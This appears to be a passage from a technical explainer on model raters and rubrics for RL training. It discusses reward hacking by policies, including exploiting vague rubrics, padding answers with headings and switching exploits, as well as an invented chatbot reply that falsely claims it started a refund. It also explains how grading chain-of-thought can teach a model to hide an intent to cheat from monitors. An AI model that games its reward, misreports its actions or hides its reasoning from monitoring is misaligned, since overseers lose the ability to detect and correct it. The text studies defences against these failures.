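The researchers tested this on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, where five people compared each pair of answers. A single person's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with the average human rating. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro had lower correlations on their own, but privileged information raised them by more than 0.35, above the single person's. Reference answers helped most, adding over 0.20. Captions added up to 0.07 when the rater had no reference answer, and very little when it had one.

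People also improved when they received the same information, though by less, which makes beating a single person less impressive. The paper is also inconsistent about who wrote the guidelines. In one passage, researchers wrote them to focus on correctness, but in another, a model wrote them from the human ratings for each prompt. If the second account is right, the guidelines revealed part of the answer.

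With guidelines, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.1% to 94.4% and Flash's from 82.1% to 88.0%, so Flash with guidelines matched the more expensive Pro without them. A model wrote the guidelines for each of the ten subsets of chat and safety questions, using only 20 rated examples per subset.

With privileged information, Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate fell from 20.0% to 9.1% for formatting bias and from 73.3% to 63.6% for length bias, but it hardly changed for self-preference (43.3% to 45.5%). The first percentage in each pair matches a count out of 30 and the second a count out of 11 or 22, so the samples may have been very small. A reference answer also doesn't protect against worthless answers, since the raters that accepted lone punctuation marks had the correct solution in their prompts.

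### Reasoning that the rater should not read

Some information is better kept from the rater, such as the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that does not.

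Suppose a rater reads the chain of thought and lowers the reward whenever it mentions cheating. The policy can then avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Training reinforces both equally, and if the policy learns the second, developers can no longer rely on the chain of thought to detect cheating.

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought hidden from the graders that set the reward, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders accidentally received it. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI now measures how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release.

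A rater that sees only the final answer, and not the reasoning, can't detect a plan to cheat. A separate monitor can read the chain of thought, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. The rater still needs to see the log of an agent's commands and tool calls.

### How changes to a rubric affect agreement

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) kept the human ratings fixed and changed only the model rater's rubric. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on school essays and on chatbot answers to detailed instructions. One version put all the criteria in a single prompt, and another gave each criterion its own prompt. A third also added context, where available, and three examples, of high, medium and low quality.

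The table shows Kendall's tau with the human ratings. The essay rows cover word choice for one of the three essay topics.

| Task and rater | All criteria together | One criterion per prompt | With examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

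Separate prompts made the largest difference on the instruction task, where the rater answered a list of yes-or-no questions. When it answered them all in one prompt, it answered yes far too often. With separate prompts, a rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls instead of one.

Examples helped GPT-4o on the essays but lowered Llama's agreement on word choice. They had little effect on the instruction task, probably because each instruction had its own questions and the examples answered different ones.

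Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't always help. When the raters gave a single overall score for how well an answer followed its instructions, tau was higher than with separate criteria, at 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.470 for Llama. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because counting yes answers gives every question the same weight, while people consider some more important. The comparison is loose because the overall scores and the yes-or-no answers come from different sets of human labels. Both raters are fairly old. A team with a validation set can test its own edits in the same way.

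### A weak rubric, rewritten

In this invented example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether he can return headphones that he bought 20 days ago and has opened. The shop refunds opened items within 14 days and exchanges faulty ones within a year. A hurried developer might write four criteria worth one point each:

- The answer addresses the customer's question.
- It explains the returns policy.
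- It is clear and well organised.
- It is friendly.

Now suppose the chatbot replies: "Great question! **Returns:** you have 30 days, so you're covered. **Next steps:** I've started your refund. Happy to help!" A rater that hasn't been given the shop's policy could give this four out of four, even though the deadline is wrong and the chatbot hasn't started a refund. Vague criteria are also easy to exploit because they fit almost any prompt, so a model that learns to add headings earns the point for organisation on almost all of them.

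A better rubric includes the facts and penalises errors:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the 14-day refund period for opened items has passed | +2 |
| States that the shop exchanges faulty items within a year | +1 |
| Answers the customer's question in the first sentence | +1 |
| Gives a deadline or condition that is not in the shop's policy | −2 |
| Claims an action that does not appear in the chatbot's log | −2 |

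The false reply now scores −4. The penalties also matter for better replies. Suppose a reply meets the first three criteria but invents a rule that customers need the original box. It scores 2, while the same reply without the invented rule scores 4. If the rubric had only the three positive criteria, both replies would score 4, and training would not discourage the invention. The medical rubrics in the previous section had this weakness, with about 90% of their weight on things to include.

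Wang and colleagues mention negative constraints as a way to reduce reward hacking, but someone has to think of the errors and write the criteria. Heavy penalties can also make a policy evasive. In the example, "Please contact the shop" scores 0, while a reply that gets the refund period right but makes two false claims can score −2. If the policy often makes mistakes, saying almost nothing is its safest option. Required content therefore needs to earn enough points to make a reasonable attempt worthwhile.

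### RubricArmor: attacking the rubric before training

Writing careful rubrics by hand is too slow for thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write them. RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for weaknesses in these rubrics before a policy can exploit them:

1. A model writes a rubric for the prompt.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
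3. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

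In one of the paper's examples, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check on the location. The repair model must limit each criterion to one requirement, include the facts needed to check it, and avoid rewarding the same thing twice.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, using GPT-4.1-mini to apply them. Rubrics written directly by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. The gain came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench).

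Accuracy was higher when the attacker wrote deliberately bad answers. It was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The gain also depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, it was 11.5 percentage points with Flash-Lite but only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, whose original rubrics were already much better.

The researchers then trained three small Qwen policies on rubrics for 2,000 user prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Qwen2.5 3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. These results are only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents hacking, because the researchers didn't track a gold score during training. The ratings of the final answers also came from GPT-4.1,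 the model that the refusal trick in the previous section misled.

RubricArmor needs many model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. Its main weakness is the quality judge. If the judge mistakes a harmless feature for a defect, the rubric gains a criterion that penalises good answers. The attacker may also miss flaws that a policy would find over hundreds of training steps.

### Rubric Dropout: changing the reward at each step

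Even a repaired rubric is a fixed target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the target less predictable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, 16 in the experiments.
2. The rater scores every answer on the full rubric.
3. The training procedure randomly drops a fraction of the criteria, usually 30 to 50%, but always keeps at least three.
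4. It calculates each answer's reward from the remaining criteria, using the same ones for the whole group.
5. It converts the rewards into GRPO advantages and updates the policy. At the next step, it draws a new selection.

GRPO compares the answers in a group with one another, so they all need to be scored on the same criteria. Suppose two identical answers each meet five of ten criteria, and the procedure keeps a separate set of five criteria for each answer. One answer could get 1.0 and the other 0, and the policy would learn from that difference even though the answers are the same.

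Dropout makes the reward less dependable for answers that rely on a single criterion. Suppose answer A is 4 points above its group's average because of one heavily weighted criterion, while answer B is 4 points above because of four criteria that contribute 1 point each. With 50% dropout, each answer's lead averages 2 points. A's lead is always either 4 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2. B's lead has a standard deviation of 1, which makes it steadier from step to step. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an unproven intuition.

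They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training rater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold rater, on benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the average gold score, in percent, late in training (steps 400 to 600):

| Policy | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
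| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, all three 8B policies peaked near step 200. By step 600, the policy without dropout had lost 21.5 points and the one with 50% dropout had lost 16.4. The policy without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a gold rater.

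The best dropout rate varied with policy size and subject. In a test of five rates on medical questions with the 8B policy, those from 20 to 50% did at least as well as no dropout. A rate of 60% did slightly worse, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

A rubric can also repeat one requirement in several criteria. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure, 50% dropout removes all three about 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which would remove all three 50% of the time. Block Dropout improved the gold score further for every policy size in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late medical score from 28.2 to 27.0, perhaps because it concentrated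 training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Dropout takes one line of code and no extra rater calls. But it can't add a criterion the rubric lacks, and a trick that satisfies most criteria at once will still earn a reward at nearly every step.

### Rules, drift penalties and retraining

Developers can reserve the model rater for questions that code can't answer. In the headphones example, a program can check that a reply has at most 80 words and look up in the log whether the chatbot started a refund. If failing either check sets the reward to zero, confident wording can't raise it. Rules work well for word counts, fixed formats and code that must pass tests. They are less reliable for free text, where a correct answer can take many forms.

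The penalty for drifting from the starting model applies to every kind of answer. Shan and Shao give the usual objective:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 0.5 at a KL divergence of 20, and a real improvement raises it by 0.2 at a divergence of 15. With β = 0.01, the trick gains 0.30 after the penalty and the improvement gains 0.05. With β = 0.03, the trick loses 0.10 and the improvement loses 0.25. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but applies to tricks and improvements alike, which is consistent with its poor results in the previous section's experiments.

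Retraining the rater is more targeted. The team collects answers that earned an undeserved reward, has people confirm the mistakes, and trains the rater to reject them. The team then checks the new rater on the original validation set and restarts the policy from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began. Without the restart, the policy would still exploit the old flaw often, and the new rater will reward it again in any case its retraining didn't cover.

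One round of retraining is rarely enough. When one exploit stopped working in the maths experiments, the policies switched to another within 10 or 20 steps. Some systems update the rubric or rater continuously as the policy changes, but Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift from their original purpose. A set of human labels that the updates never change can reveal this drift.

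### Panels and shared errors

A policy that has to convince several raters should find it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them. How much harder depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose three raters are each wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

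If three raters are each wrong 20% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also wrong 20% of the time, so using all three is no more accurate than using one.

Real panels are between these extremes. A common formula converts the average correlation between the raters' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, using items that had each been labeled by 100 people. On the main dataset, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of raters with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if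 their errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

The best single rater did about as well as the panel on one dataset (71.8% versus 72.0%) and better on the other two (84.2% versus 77.7%, and 91.2% versus 88.7%). But the best rater was known only after the results were in. Qwen3 32B was best on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a team that chose its rater using one dataset could have chosen wrongly for the next. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt beat each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

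Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On RewardBench, each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Three independent raters with 92% accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote, while this panel reached 93.3%.

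| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority correct, RewardBench | Effective votes, safety pairs | Majority correct, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

Mixing strong and weak models gave the most independent votes, but not always the most accurate verdicts. On RewardBench, adding the five small models to the other six raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own. The mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, although with 300 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points. A team therefore needs to test a panel's accuracy on labelled outputs as well as its effective votes.

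Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers in samples of 100 pairs, with ten raters voting on each pair. In up to 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant if all 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but not if each pair was treated as one observation.

If all three raters must accept an answer before it earns a reward in training, a trick has to mislead all of them, much as with the minority veto described earlier. If each rater errs independently 20% of the time, a bad answer passes only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, but the panel also rejects 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of good ones. Unanimity offers no protection if all three raters share the flaw that the trick exploits. Using three similarly priced models also triples the cost of every reward compared with a single one.

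### A gold rater and a rule for stopping

An expensive rater is more affordable if it checks only a sample of answers. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the gold rater cost about 20 times as much as the training rater and scored the policy every 20 steps. Suppose the training rater scores 2,000 answers per step, or 40,000 between checks. Having the gold rater score 400 answers at each check would cost as much as 8,000 of the training rater's ratings, adding 20% to the cost of rating. Using the gold rater for every reward would multiply that cost by 20.

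The gold rater should come from a different model family and score the same answers as the training rater, on prompts outside the training set. The direction of the two score curves is more informative than the size of the gap between them, which is not a useful alarm because one rater may simply be more lenient. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training rater's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in leniency can't produce that pattern, although a gold rater whose errors change as the policy changes could.

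A team can turn this into a stopping rule before training starts. One reasonable rule is to stop when the training score is still rising but the gold score has been below its best value at two checks in a row, by more than sampling error is likely to explain. Two standard errors is a workable threshold. If the change in an answer's gold score between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.25, the average change over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.25 / √400 = 0.0125, so the drop would have to exceed 0.025, or 2.5 points.

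| Step | Training rater | Gold rater | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.0% | 52.0% | Save as the best checkpoint |
| 220 | 66.0% | 51.0% | Continue, since the drop is only 1 point |
| 240 | 68.0% | 49.0% | Continue, but note the 3-point drop |
| 260 | 70.0% | 48.0% | Stop and return to step 200 |

The highest of many noisy scores is usually slightly inflated by chance, so some of the later drop may not be real. Rating the best checkpoint and the later one again on new prompts would settle this. The gold rater is also used to choose the best checkpoint, so the final evaluation should rely on people or on a rater that was not used for that choice.

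The gold rater needs its own comparison with human labels. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the three raters in their gold panel scored a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 against human graders, about the level at which people agree with each other on similar tasks. That check used a fixed set of answers, so it can't rule out a trick that misleads both the training rater and the gold rater.

People therefore need to read some of the policy's answers during training. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one example. If it appears in 1%, a sample of 100 has only a 63% chance. Adding the answers with the highest training scores, and those on which the two raters disagree most, to the sample makes rarer tricks easier to find. Reviewers should also compare the sampled answers with answers from early in training.

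The team can use simple statistics to decide when to look more closely at a policy's answers. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer from the 8B policy reached the length limit, and many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A program that tracked average length and the share of answers cut off at the limit would have flagged the change without any rater.
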